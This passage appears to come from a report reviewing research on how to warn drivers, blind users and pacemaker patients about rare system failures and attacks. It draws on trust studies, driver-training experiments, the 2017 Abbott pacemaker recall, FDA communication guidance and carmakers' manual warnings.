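Sandman and colleagues also ran experiments comparing radiation from nuclear waste with radiation from radon, a gas that seeps naturally out of the ground. They designed the nuclear waste case to provoke outrage. When the risks were identical, people found the nuclear waste much more threatening, and the gap was about as large as the one produced by a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When people were told how the radiation compared with normal levels, the gap was still as large as that from about a 2,000-fold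 difference. The researchers thought that explanations from the distrusted source of a problem might not help much, and that a trusted, neutral source could do better. A carmaker whose cars have been fooled may therefore do better to point owners to an independent test than to offer its own comparison.

Anecdotes, such as a video of a car braking for a fake stop sign, make small probabilities harder to understand. Ancker and colleagues found that anecdotes are one of the few things that affect behaviour as well as perception, and *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information or decision aids* (2024) reports that statistics do not cancel this effect. Companies have no sound figure for the chance of an attack, so their notices cannot even include a statistic to set against the video.

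Repeated reassurance is unlikely to help. Sunstein cites studies in which people became more concerned about a tiny risk after discussing it, even when most of the discussion was believable assurances that the danger was minute. He suggests that talking about a danger makes it easier to imagine. A sentence telling drivers what to do about attacks on road signs is therefore likely to alarm them less than a page of reassurance.

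## What do users do when they are told that a system can fail?

Drivers can understand a warning and still drive as they did before. Researchers have studied this mainly with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and with systems that steer to keep a car in its lane. Both depend on cameras or other sensors and need a driver who is ready to take over. None of the main experiments tested road-sign recognition, so their findings apply to misread signs only by analogy.

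### One car with two names

Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, gave 90 drivers the same car, with an assistance system that steered and controlled the speed on motorways. Half learned that the system was called DriveAssist, and half that it was called AutonoDrive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, published the study.

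The DriveAssist training stressed the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. The AutonoDrive training stressed what the system could do and how much work it would save, and its pictures showed a smiling driver with her hands behind her head. Neither version contained anything false or left out important safety information.

After the training, all but two of the 90 drivers knew they had to keep watching the road. But the AutonoDrive group had much more faith in the car. In each of the eight situations on the questionnaire, including one with a deer walking towards the lane, they were more confident that the car would avoid a collision without help. They were also more likely to believe that it would slow down when the speed limit dropped, which it could not do.

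Each driver then took the car about 31 miles along a motorway, with a researcher in the passenger seat.

| Measure | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, first sample of driving | 61% | 81% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel, all samples | 77% | 88% |
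| Time with feet away from the pedals, all samples | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than five seconds to take the wheel when the system switched off | 6% | 23% |

The first four differences are statistically significant. The last is the most worrying but also the least certain. The researchers' main test was whether drivers took the wheel within four seconds, and it found no significant difference between the names. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's own summary (2020) lists the five-second difference among its key findings without mentioning this result. The hands-off figures also need careful interpretation, because the system allows hands-off driving as long as drivers watch the road.

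A company can therefore print every limit accurately and still give customers a false impression if the name, photographs and tone suggest something else. But the experiment had no group with neutral training, so it can't show whether AutonoDrive raised people's confidence or DriveAssist lowered it. The DriveAssist training also combined messages about limits and responsibility, and the results don't show which mattered.

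### What driving does to a warning

Both groups became more confident after driving, sometimes wrongly. Before the drive, 27% of the DriveAssist group believed that the car would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high. After half an hour of smooth motorway driving, 62% believed it, although the system could not do this. After the drive, the AutonoDrive group was also more confident than the DriveAssist group that the system could cope with direct glare at sunset.

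An in-person demonstration had a similar effect. Drivers who had watched a researcher use the system found their training more useful than did drivers who had seen a video or read a booklet. They also kept their feet away from the pedals for longer and were the least likely to take the wheel within four seconds.

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control: an accurate one, one that left out possible problems, or one that added problems that did not exist. The participants then made three trips in a driving simulator over six weeks. People who had read about nonexistent problems trusted the system least at first, but their trust grew with use, as did the trust of people with the accurate description. Trust fell among people whose description had left out the problems, and they ended with the lowest trust.

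This is a good commercial argument for honesty, but it depends on customers running into the problems. A driver whose car dangerously misreads a sign once every 10 million miles will almost certainly never find out that the company didn't disclose this. Companies therefore have the least incentive to be honest about remote risks.

People also forget rare problems. In a later study, Beggiato and three colleagues (2015) trained 15 people to use adaptive cruise control and had each of them drive the same route ten times over two months. Trust settled after about the fifth drive, or 3.5 hours, and the drivers tended to forget the system's limits that they had not met on the road. Drivers would probably forget a warning about attacks on road signs in the same way, since hardly any of them will knowingly meet such an attack.

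Too much initial trust can do harm before experience corrects it. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave drivers in a German simulator either a trust-promoting or a trust-lowering introduction to a car that could drive itself in some conditions. Drivers who got the trust-promoting introduction spent more time looking away from the road. They were also slower to respond when they had to take back control in a critical situation, and more likely to crash.

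### Teaching limits or teaching responsibility

Carmakers usually warn drivers by listing the situations in which a system may not work. Researchers at the University of Toronto doubt that this is the best use of a driver's attention. In *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (2022), DeGuzman and Donmez compared it with reminding drivers that they are still in charge. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

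In one study, 61 people each watched one of two videos, both about eight minutes long. The limits video covered 41 situations in which cruise control or lane keeping might fail, which left less than 12 seconds for each. The responsibility video covered only two, a slower vehicle cutting in and a stretch of road without lane markings. It showed each situation twice, first with a driver who looked at a phone and crashed, then with one who watched the road and took over in time.

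Participants watched 16 clips of real driving before the video, after it, and again at least four weeks later, and said whether they would take control. Drivers needed to take control in half of the clips. The two groups were equally good at telling these clips from the rest, and they knew about equally well where the systems would fail, so seeing 39 more situations brought no measurable gain in knowledge.

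The limits video made people more negative about the systems. Immediately afterwards, its viewers tended to say that the systems would fail and that they would take over from them, whether or not they needed to. They also trusted the systems less in situations the systems could handle. By the follow-up, this tendency to expect failure had largely gone, perhaps because people had forgotten part of the list.

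In *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the thesis that includes this experiment, DeGuzman (2023) reports that two viewers of the limits video who had never used such systems said they wouldn't use them at all. One asked "what's the point?" if the driver still has to pay full attention. Of the 16 inexperienced people who saw the limits video, seven (44%) were less interested in the systems afterwards, compared with 13% in the other groups. However, statistical tests found no significant association between interest and either the video or experience.

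Two other inexperienced viewers drew the opposite conclusion. Knowing where the systems would fail made them more comfortable doing other things everywhere else. One of them described those other places as having a "green light". A list of exceptions can therefore lead people to treat unlisted situations as safe, even though no list covers every way a vision system can fail.

The responsibility video did not eliminate distraction either. Before training, 61% of all participants said they would be more likely to do something else while driving with the systems on than with them off. Afterwards, about half still said so.

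### The simulator results

The 2022 experiment measured only what people said they would do. The Toronto team then had drivers do a tablet task, similar to searching for a song, while driving in a simulator. The simulated car flashed a warning when a driver looked away for three seconds and beeped after four. Some drivers had seen a limits video, some a responsibility video and some no video. Each driver faced eight situations in which the car had to slow down to avoid a collision, and in half of these the system could not brake hard enough on its own.

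The thesis covers 40 drivers. Before there was any sign of trouble, the responsibility group made 65% fewer long glances at the tablet (three seconds or more) than the limits group and 75% fewer than the untrained group. At about 60 mph, a car travels some 80 metres in three seconds.

The responsibility group also took control earlier than both other groups. DeGuzman and her co-authors report a slightly different result in a later journal article covering 47 drivers, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024). There, both the responsibility group and the untrained drivers took over faster than the group that had learned about limits. The best-supported conclusion is therefore that the limits video made drivers slower to take over. The evidence that the responsibility video made them faster than no training is weaker.

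The extra attention did not clearly make the drivers safer. In the thesis, training had no significant effect on whether drivers took over, how hard they braked or how close they came to the vehicle in front. Some of the gains appeared only in situations like those in the video. Drivers in the responsibility group were more likely than untrained drivers to prepare for a car about to change lanes, but not for a line of braking vehicles, a situation the video had not covered. The choice of example may therefore matter a great deal, which is another reason to put low sun or fog ahead of a doctored sign.

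The Toronto experiments are small and come from a single research group. The two approaches also overlap, because the responsibility video taught two limits in detail. In the interviews, 14 viewers of that video whose interest in the systems had not changed said they had learned more about the limits of the sensors. Only one viewer of the much longer list of limits said the same.

### Experiments that complicate the choice

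In a 2026 experiment in Japan, 55 drivers with no experience of automated driving systems received a five-minute briefing and then supervised a simulated car for 15 minutes, until the vehicle ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. Twenty drivers received a basic briefing, 15 heard mainly about the system's capabilities, and 20 mainly about its limits. After the car prompted them to take over, the capability group responded faster than the limits group, but no faster than the basic group.

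This seems to contradict the AAA Foundation's experiment, in which stressing capabilities made drivers overconfident, but "capabilities" meant very different things in the two studies. The AutonoDrive training was promotional, while the Japanese briefing explained how the car's cameras detect other vehicles, why bad weather spoils the images, and why an alert might come late. The briefing gave drivers a reason for the limits, and they also looked at the dashboard display more.

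The basic briefing was also close to a responsibility message, since it told drivers in a few sentences to monitor the road and to take over when an alert sounded. Drivers who received the extra material in the capability briefing were not significantly faster than those who received the basic one.

None of the briefings changed how trust developed. Trust rose in every group, and in the limits group it rose from 52 to 72 on a scale of 0 to 100. Drivers whose trust grew more also reported more mind-wandering. Using a car that works seems to affect trust more than a five-minute briefing on when it won't work.

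In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025), Zhang, Kim and Brennan tested the effects of teaching drivers about limits and responsibility together. All 60 drivers in their first experiment learned what the systems do and where they fail. One group also received feedback on their answers to questions, and another learned about distraction, awareness of the road and misplaced trust. A second experiment with 60 more drivers compared videos with training in a real car. Every kind of training improved knowledge, but none led to significantly better decisions about switching the systems off where they would not work reliably.

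The strongest reason to doubt that the responsibility approach is a general solution is that adding the message to a full account of the limits did not produce the gains seen in Toronto. There, the message largely replaced the list of limits. The message may work only when it is the main thing people hear, or the Toronto gains may not hold up in larger studies. The studies may also have measured different kinds of behavior, since switching a system off is a deliberate decision and glancing at a tablet is mostly a habit.

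Teaching people a system's limits doesn't always make them use it less, either. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave 36 middle-aged and older drivers either extracts from owners' manuals, a short illustrated summary of how the systems work and fail, or practice in a simulator. Drivers given the summary scored higher on a quiz than drivers given the manuals, and on the road they switched on lane keeping 1.4 times as often and cruise control 1.45 times as often. The researchers interpret this as safer use, but activation counts don't measure whether the drivers were paying attention.

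### Names, reminders and unread manuals

Many drivers never see a warning printed in the manual. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of early owners of cars with such systems, in which fewer than half had consulted the manual. Most drivers learn by trial and error, which is unlikely to teach them about an error that occurs once in several million miles.

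Greatbatch and his co-authors asked drivers to take a new electric car on a 107-mile route and left training materials in the car without telling anyone to use them. Every driver had a booklet on the passenger seat. Some could also play short interactive messages while driving, and others could watch a video while parked. More than 80% of the drivers with the interactive messages completed most or all of them, and drivers were significantly more likely to report using the messages than the video or the booklet. The researchers did not test whether anyone drove better afterwards. They had also chosen quiet stretches of road for the messages, which a carmaker could not do for every customer.

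Reminders can also appear on the dashboard. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 people displays for seven kinds of automation. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Assisted Mode", usually with a short reminder, such as "Please supervise and correct". The other group saw marketing-style names, such as "Premium Cruise", without reminders. The first group correctly identified the user's role 73% of the time, compared with 50% for the second. The gap was especially clear for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road.

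The groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew whether activities such as napping or watching a film were allowed, and even the better-informed group was right only 53% of the time. All participants worked for the German federal road research institute, though outside its automotive division, so ordinary buyers might do worse. The names and the reminders changed together, so the experiment can't show which helped. It tested understanding on a computer and involved no driving.

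### Where attacks belong in a list of limits

A carmaker that adds adversarial attacks to a long list of limits would be using the approach that did worst in the Toronto experiments. Most drivers would forget the warning. The few who remembered it might think less of the whole system, or might conclude that they could relax wherever they saw no sign of tampering.

The alternative is to mention attacks as one reason for a rule that drivers already need, such as "Read the signs yourself, because the display can be wrong". The rule works whatever causes the error, including causes nobody has thought of yet.

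None of these studies tested either version with attacks included, and drivers might respond differently to a warning about attacks than to one about fog. Like terrorism in the flight insurance study, sabotage is easy to picture, so one sentence about it might stand out from 41 about ordinary limits and lead drivers to stop using the system. A company could test this by giving some drivers the rule with the sentence about attacks and others the rule without it, then recording their glances, their takeovers and whether they keep the system on.

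### How people react to hacked cars

Most research on attacks has put people through a simulated one. In *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays*, 38 people rode in a simulated car that drove itself under some conditions. Each person experienced an obvious failure, in which ransomware appeared on the car's display, and a silent one, in which the indicators stopped working. Trust fell after both, but more after the ransomware. Some scores were so low that the researchers wondered whether attacks cause outright distrust, which would be more serious than reduced trust.

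A false road sign is more like the silent failure, because drivers get no warning that an attack is under way. Those who noticed the mistake might trust the display a little less, but they would have no reason to feel targeted.

*One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article from the Australian university UNSW, makes the much stronger claim that if self-driving cars were hacked today, most of the people tested in Britain, Japan and Australia would never get into one again. The study it cites was still under review. The people tested were also predicting their own behavior, and they may change their minds when a self-driving taxi is cheap and convenient. The finding is best read as a sign of how strongly people feel right after thinking about a hack.

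Other researchers say there is little evidence. Payre (2022) noted that drivers' responses to cyberattacks had received little attention. Alam, Bryans and colleagues make the same point about passengers in driverless taxis in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*. They took 50 people on simulated rides with and without attacks. *The Effects of Cyber Readiness and Response on Human Trust* describes an online experiment that tested whether a company's preparation and response affect trust. Participants watched an animated driverless car complete several manoeuvres before an unspecified attack.

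These experiments are useful to a company planning its response to an attack. They are much less useful for writing a notice, because people who have just watched a car get hacked are in a very different position from people who have read that it could happen. None of the experiments compared people who had read a warning about attacks with people who had not, or measured whether such a warning makes drivers watch the road more closely.

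The public was already wary of self-driving cars before most people had seen a driverless taxi. Singer and Jenness cite a 2020 survey by the American Automobile Association in which only 12% of Americans said they would trust a vehicle to drive itself with them inside. That figure is several years old, and it measures general trust in self-driving cars, not fear of attacks specifically. Such feelings can change quickly. In Singer and Jenness's own study, drivers in both groups found the assistance system less scary after half an hour with it.

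Many people distrust driverless cars they have never used, while people who use driver assistance soon come to trust it too much. This is another reason to give the two groups different messages.

### Users who cannot check the picture

A blind person who uses software to describe a photograph usually cannot check the description, whereas a driver can compare the dashboard with the road. MacLeod and colleagues (2017) studied what happens when the description is wrong. They first interviewed six blind or visually impaired people about computer-generated captions for pictures on social media. The participants trusted the captions a great deal, and when a caption did not fit the message around it, they tended to invent details to explain the mismatch.

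The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind or visually impaired people and varied the wording of the captions. Wording that stressed the chance of an error made people more likely to conclude that a mismatched caption was wrong. Wording that stressed the chance of being right made them more likely to assume that some detail was missing. Both wordings can express the same confidence, so they differ in which possibility they bring to the reader's mind.

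The warning in this experiment came with each caption, when the person had to decide whether to believe it. That is a big advantage over a notice that someone reads once, when they buy the product. It only works if the software can roughly estimate when it is likely to be wrong, though, and an adversarial attack may produce a wrong answer with high confidence. Putting the same warning on every caption would avoid this problem, but people would probably learn to ignore it.

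Telling users to check the result themselves is also useless if they can't see the picture. A notice for these users has to name a check they can carry out, such as taking a second photograph from another angle or asking a sighted person before acting on a description of a medicine label. For a risky decision, the best advice may be not to rely on the software alone.

### Too little trust and too much

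Undertrust can be dangerous because some of these systems save lives. Zhang, Guo and colleagues cite a US government analysis in which cars with lane-keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash than similar cars without it. Suppose the owners of some model would have 100 such crashes without the system and 76 with it, where every figure except the 24% reduction is invented. If an alarming notice led one owner in ten to switch the system off, the expected number would rise to 78.4. The notice would have to prevent more than two fatal crashes in some other way to offset this, and nobody has yet traced a crash to an attack on a vision system.

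The 24% is only a rough guide to what an owner loses, because it compares cars that have the equipment with cars that don't. Some owners in the first group had probably switched it off, which would make the benefit to people who use it larger than 24%. Buyers of better-equipped cars may also drive more carefully, which would make the benefit smaller.

Overtrust can do more harm than distrust. An owner who refuses to use driver assistance loses only the benefit it would have brought, but one who trusts it enough to stop watching the road may be in more danger than with no system at all. Failures that need a driver to step in are also common. Zhang, Kim and Brennan cite 2022 road tests of five systems that combine steering with speed control, in which something went wrong about once every eight miles, usually with the lane keeping. At that rate, a driver who used such a system for 4,000 miles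 a year would have to deal with about 500 problems.

Whether too much or too little trust is the greater danger depends on what the system does. Lane-keeping assistance that steps in only when the car drifts, or a speed warning that sounds only when the driver is too fast, protects people while they do the driving themselves. The main danger is that owners will switch it off, so a notice should make the benefit clear and keep its warning about errors short. When a system steers for miles at a time, drivers are tempted to look away, so it is better for a notice to leave them slightly too cautious than slightly too relaxed.

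With a driverless taxi, trust affects only whether people ride. Scaring them away does harm if the taxi is safer than how they would otherwise travel, but so does reassuring them if it is less safe. A company that can't yet show whether its taxi is safer has no basis for telling nervous passengers that their fear is more dangerous than the ride.

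## What can be learned from warnings about medical devices that could be hacked?

Makers of pacemakers have already had to warn people about an attack that nobody had seen outside a demonstration. A pacemaker sits under the skin of the chest and sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly or irregularly. Many models exchange data by radio with equipment in a clinic or at home. This connection helps doctors notice problems early, but it could also give an attacker access to the device.

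### The pacemaker notice of August 2017

*Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) traces the best-known case to a 2016 report by Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices. The report disclosed weaknesses that the security company MedSec had found in pacemakers made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017. Patients therefore first heard about the problem from people who stood to profit from bad news, a year before a fix for the pacemakers themselves was ready.

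BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reproduces the notice that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued on 29 August 2017. The FDA named six models, with 465,000 devices implanted in the United States, and confirmed that an intruder could drain the battery or make the device pace the heart wrongly. It wrote that there were "no known reports of patient harm". Abbott wrote in a letter to doctors, *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), that it had received no reports of device compromise. Abbott's statement was broader because it also covered intrusions that harmed no one.

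The fix was a software update that a doctor or technician had to install in person. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The notice gave failure rates from St. Jude's earlier updates, and the last two columns below convert them into counts.

| Malfunction during the update | Rate in the notice | Per 100,000 updates | Expected if all 465,000 patients had the update |
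|---|---|---|---|
| Old software reloads after an incomplete update | 0.161% | 161 | About 749 |
| Loss of the device's programmed settings | 0.023% | 23 | About 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 3 | About 14 |

The FDA also listed loss of diagnostic data, with "none reported". Abbott's letter has "not reported" instead, which could also mean that nobody had a figure.

### A number for the fix and none for the attack

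Patients and doctors had to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk of the update, but the notice gave a figure only for the update. Some doctors estimated the risk of an attack themselves. Fox Business' October 2017 article *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* quoted Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital in Connecticut, who spoke of a "one-in-a-billion chance" of a hack. If he was right, a pacemaker was 30,000 times more likely to lose its function during the update than to be hacked. His hospital did not recommend the update, and neither did the cardiology department at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA called the vulnerabilities an "unacceptable" risk and cautioned doctors against assuming that the chance of a hack was too low to matter.

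Neither side had data on attackers, but the notice could still have helped by stating how likely a harmful hack had to be for the update to be worthwhile. Suppose a harmful hack and a complete loss of function from the update are equally bad, and the update eliminates the risk of a hack. The update is then worthwhile if more than 3 in 100,000 patients, or about 14 of the 465,000, would otherwise suffer a harmful hack during the remaining life of the device. Doctors could have argued about whether 14 was plausible, which is easier than arguing about "very low". The threshold would be higher for patients whose hearts depend on the pacemaker for every beat, because losing its function would hurt them most. The FDA advised doctors to consider updating those patients' pacemakers at sites with backup pacing equipment.

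Most patients in the published studies did not get the update. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* cites a study of 10,854 patients, in which about a quarter got it, and a Canadian study of 155, in which six (3.9%) did. Younger patients, men and people with newer implants were the most likely to accept it. These figures reflect doctors' choices as well as patients', since some patients never heard about the update from their doctor.

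The update seems to have gone well. Fox Business reported at least 12 claims of malfunctions in its first two months, none involving serious harm, but Abbott declined to say how many patients had received the update, so outsiders could not calculate a rate. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* reports no pacing failures in a study where 25% of patients had the update at their next visit, apparently the same study of 10,854. By the rule of three, about 2,700 updates without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 11 in 10,000, so the study was too small to confirm the 3 in 100,000 in the notice. According to Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019), doctors updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators worldwide in 24 months. That total covers more countries and more kinds of device than the 465,000 in the notice, so the two figures do not give the share of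 American pacemaker patients who accepted.

### How the FDA wrote its advice

On 10 September 2019, the FDA asked its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee how it should tell patients about security weaknesses in medical devices. It also showed four messages, written by its own staff and by companies, to a panel whose members stand in for the public. In October 2020 it published a discussion paper for public comment, which led a year later to *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* (2021). The document is not binding, and the FDA states that it creates no regulatory expectations.

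The FDA advises companies to explain the risk and its urgency near the top of the message, followed by what the patient should do. If patients don't need to do anything, companies should say so, because readers may otherwise think the company forgot to include instructions. Companies should also say when an action only partly removes the risk. When nobody knows how likely an attack is, the committee wanted a balanced account of risks and benefits, with emphasis on the benefits of a lifesaving device.

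The FDA also recommends writing "no known exploits at this time" instead of "no exploits" when there is no way to detect an attack, and explaining why nobody can be certain. An exploit here is an actual use of the weakness. Without the explanation, readers may assume that somebody has been looking for attacks and would have noticed one. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) reviewed all 18 of the FDA's cybersecurity safety communications from June 2013 to January 2025 and found no reported injuries or deaths. That is encouraging, but an attack that drained a device's battery might look like an ordinary fault.

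Menon also classed 17 of the 18 communications as high severity, so the label does little to help patients decide which ones to worry about. The FDA points out that the usual technical scores for software weaknesses were not designed to measure risks to patients.

In tests of messages, a panel of readers confused the name of a vulnerability with the name of a medical device, a problem experts might not have expected. The panel preferred short messages with the device's name in the title. The FDA still wants the title to include the vulnerability's name too, because patients who have heard it on the news will search for it. It asks writers to make clear which name is which.

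The 2017 notice would have done poorly by these standards. It put the advice to patients after the technical summary, the details of the update and the advice to doctors. The advice not to remove and replace the device appeared only in the list for doctors, although patients who had just read the word "recall" probably wanted to know that first.

### The sample notice

The FDA's document ends with a mock notice about an imaginary insulin pump, headed "Your Brand X Insulin Pump May Be Affected by X Cybersecurity Risk". The notice first tells patients to contact their doctor right away if the pump's settings or insulin delivery change unexpectedly. It then explains that an unauthorised person nearby could make the pump deliver too much insulin or none, and recommends a software update. After that, it says the FDA has received no confirmed reports of this happening. The rest covers how to check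 whether a pump is affected, which symptoms need urgent treatment, and precautions for everyone with a pump, such as paying attention to its alarms.

Much of this advice works whatever the cause. Dangerously low blood sugar needs treatment whether an insulin pump was hacked, broke down or had the wrong settings, and the patient doesn't have to find out which before acting.

Contrary to the FDA's own advice, the sample also omits the benefits of the pump, any risk from the update, and how well anyone could detect an attack. It contains no probability, and the FDA did not report testing whether readers of the finished sample understood the risk or would install the update. The document is good evidence of what patients and test readers said they wanted, but much weaker evidence of what would change their behaviour.

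### Should patients be told, and by whom?

Doctors and ethicists disagree about whether patients need this information. Those who favour saying little argue that listing every conceivable risk would worry patients needlessly and take up consultation time better spent on more likely complications. John Mandrola, a heart specialist in Kentucky, told the Fox Business reporter that he would discuss the pacemaker update only with patients who asked. One patient asked and took his advice not to get the update.

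The opposing argument is that withholding the risk is paternalistic, because it lets doctors decide for patients what matters about a device inside their own bodies. Patients the FDA consulted wanted to control how much they heard, and to hear about a threat as soon as somebody identified it, even if there was no fix. John Lando, a retired communications worker with one of the Abbott pacemakers, thought a hack unlikely but had the update anyway because he would "rather be safe than sorry". Mandrola's patient made the opposite choice, and both choices were reasonable given what anyone knew. That is a good reason to offer the choice to patients who don't ask, particularly as the case for silence relied on a claim nobody could support, that the probability of a hack was tiny.

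Deciding who should warn patients is harder. Manufacturers usually inform doctors directly and patients only indirectly, yet few doctors can assess a software weakness. Regulators understand the weakness better but don't know the patient. Patients often don't know which model they have, so after a public notice clinics also get many calls from people whose devices are unaffected. A sensible compromise is for the regulator or manufacturer to explain the weakness, for the doctor to relate it to the patient's condition, and for patients to receive their device's details when they get the implant.

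### What people chose in an experiment

In *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 Americans to imagine needing a pacemaker. They could choose a connected model, which doctors could monitor remotely, or an unconnected one that was very unlikely to be hacked. The researchers varied how they described the benefit, the chance of a hack and its consequences. About two-thirds of participants probably or definitely wanted the connected model.

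| What participants read or believed | Share choosing the connected model |
|---|---|
| A hack could expose private data | 74.5% |
| A hack could cause physical harm | 59.9% |
| The likelihood of a hack was low | 69.3% |
| The source was unsure whether the device could be hacked | 59.8% |
| Participants in the top quarter for trust in their doctor | 76.7% |
| Participants in the bottom quarter for trust in their doctor | 52.0% |

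In the experiment, the connected pacemaker lost about ten percentage points when participants read "unsure" instead of "low", which suggests that a company without an estimate has a commercial reason to write "low". The experiment may overstate this loss, because participants read that the source was unsure *if* the device could be hacked. A company with a demonstrated weakness knows that its device can be hacked and is unsure only how often it will happen.

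Participants then imagined that they had chosen the connected model and that somebody had found a weakness in it. About 45% said they were likely to switch off the connection, and about as many said they were unlikely to. Their original choice of model was the best predictor of their answer. Among people who had read "low" both times, 33.9% leaned towards switching off, compared with 52.1% of those who had read "low" first and "high" later. Early reassurance did not stop people from reacting to worse news, though the researchers did not test an honest, detailed first message.

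Thompson and colleagues conclude that detailed notices increase confidence and do not alarm patients, but the evidence for this is thin. Among people who got a detailed notice from the FDA, the share with at least moderate confidence in the security information rose from 83.6% to 84.9%. Among those who got a short notice from their doctor, it fell from 87.5% to 84.2%, which left the two groups almost equal. The detailed notices also included steps patients could take to protect themselves, so the advice may have mattered more than the length. In one condition, where the likelihood of a hack was uncertain throughout, a long letter from the manufacturer reduced confidence in the device's medical value. The safest conclusion is that detail did little harm overall among participants who were not making decisions about their own hearts.

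Only 7.4% of respondents said they needed no further information. More than three-quarters wanted to know how to make a hack less likely, and almost as many wanted to know the worst that could happen.

### How far the comparison holds for cars

Thompson and colleagues found no clear difference in people's first choice between information from the doctor, the FDA and the manufacturer. But in that part of the experiment the doctor passed on the information in every case, so the result doesn't show that a carmaker's own notice would work as well as a regulator's. Car owners have no adviser equivalent to a pacemaker patient's doctor, so a carmaker's notice has to answer the questions that a patient would take to a clinic.

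The 2017 notice also named the affected models, and a clinic could look up which model a patient had. Published attack tests often don't name the cars, but a carmaker knows which of its models it has to warn about.

Consent works less well for road signs. A patient who declines a pacemaker update takes the risk personally, but a driver who ignores a warning about misread signs also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to the risk. The pacemaker attack also required high skill and closeness to the patient, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government advisory, whereas one altered sign could affect every vulnerable car that passes it. The FDA largely left the decision to patients, but a carmaker should not leave the whole decision to individual owners.

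A patient can do nothing while an intruder changes a pacemaker's settings, but a supervising driver can read a road sign and ignore the car's display. A warning can therefore protect drivers before any fix exists, which strengthens the case for telling them early. However, drivers have to keep checking signs on every trip, whereas a patient needs only one short clinic visit, and experiments on driver training suggest that people soon relax. Passengers in driverless taxis are more like patients, although they can decide before each ride whether to take it.

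Software updates are usually less worrying for cars than for pacemakers. An update can introduce new errors in either, but a car can stay parked until a faulty update is fixed, while a patient who depends on a pacemaker can't go without it. Carmakers therefore have less reason than Abbott had to let each user decide whether to install an update.

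## What do companies tell the public now, and what do they keep back?

In 2017, the FDA told pacemaker patients which models an intruder could interfere with. Carmakers explain the weaknesses of road-sign recognition mainly in owner's manuals, which list many ways the camera can fail but rarely mention deliberate attacks.

### What the manuals list

Carmakers largely agree on the ordinary causes of errors in reading road signs. Tesla's *Speed Assist*, a page of the Model Y manual, warns of rain, snow, fog, bright light, an obstructed windscreen, hidden signs and out-of-date maps. Toyota's *Road Sign Assist (RSA)* adds bent signs, signs meant only for lorries, and stickers on the back of the vehicle ahead. Hyundai's *Intelligent Speed Limit Assist Malfunction and Limitations* lists 30 causes, including a driver ignoring the navigation system's directions. Mazda's *Traffic Sign Recognition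 System (TSR)* includes badly inflated tyres and luggage heavy enough to tilt the car. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, for 2027 models, includes advertisements near a sign.

Honda is the most open about the kinds of error its system can make. Its *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* lists the conditions in which the system may miss a sign, identify it late or get it wrong, and separately lists those in which it may display signs that "do not exist at all".

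| Manual | Causes listed | Entry closest to deliberate tampering | Instruction to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 9 | Signs concealed by objects | Do not rely on the system for the speed limit |
| Toyota | 13 | Dirty, faded, tilted or bent signs | Pay attention, because safe driving is solely your responsibility |
| Hyundai | 30 | Damaged or contaminated signs | Always set your speed to the local limit |
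| Mazda (CX-30) | 23 | Bent or warped signs | Always check the signs by eye |
| Honda | More than 30 | Rotated or damaged signs | None in the lists |
| Kia | More than 30 | Bent signs | Follow the speed limit, which is your responsibility |

None of the six makers gives an error rate in these lists, and none mentions a person altering a sign to deceive the camera. BMW comes closest in its 2023 X5 manual, which warns that the system may give incorrect information when "objects, stickers, or paint" conceal all or part of a sign. That covers stickers placed as a prank or as an attack. But an owner who reads the warning will expect a sign that causes errors to look concealed, and a driver may still be able to read a sign that has fooled the camera.

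Volvo is more misleading. On *Road Sign Information (RSI)*, a support page for an older model, it tells drivers that the camera has "the same limitations as the human eye". A driver who believed this would assume that the car can read any sign the driver can. But Ma and colleagues' false signs fooled two cars on almost every pass, while they fooled only a minority of the people who studied pictures of them.

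Tesla gives the opposite advice in *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, which warns drivers never to assume that the car can see a stop sign just because they can. The warning applies to fog, glare and attacks alike, and it may be the most useful sentence in these manuals. Tesla also admits there that the car may slow down unexpectedly after wrongly detecting a stop sign. In *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla adds that the car can swerve suddenly even when conditions seem normal.

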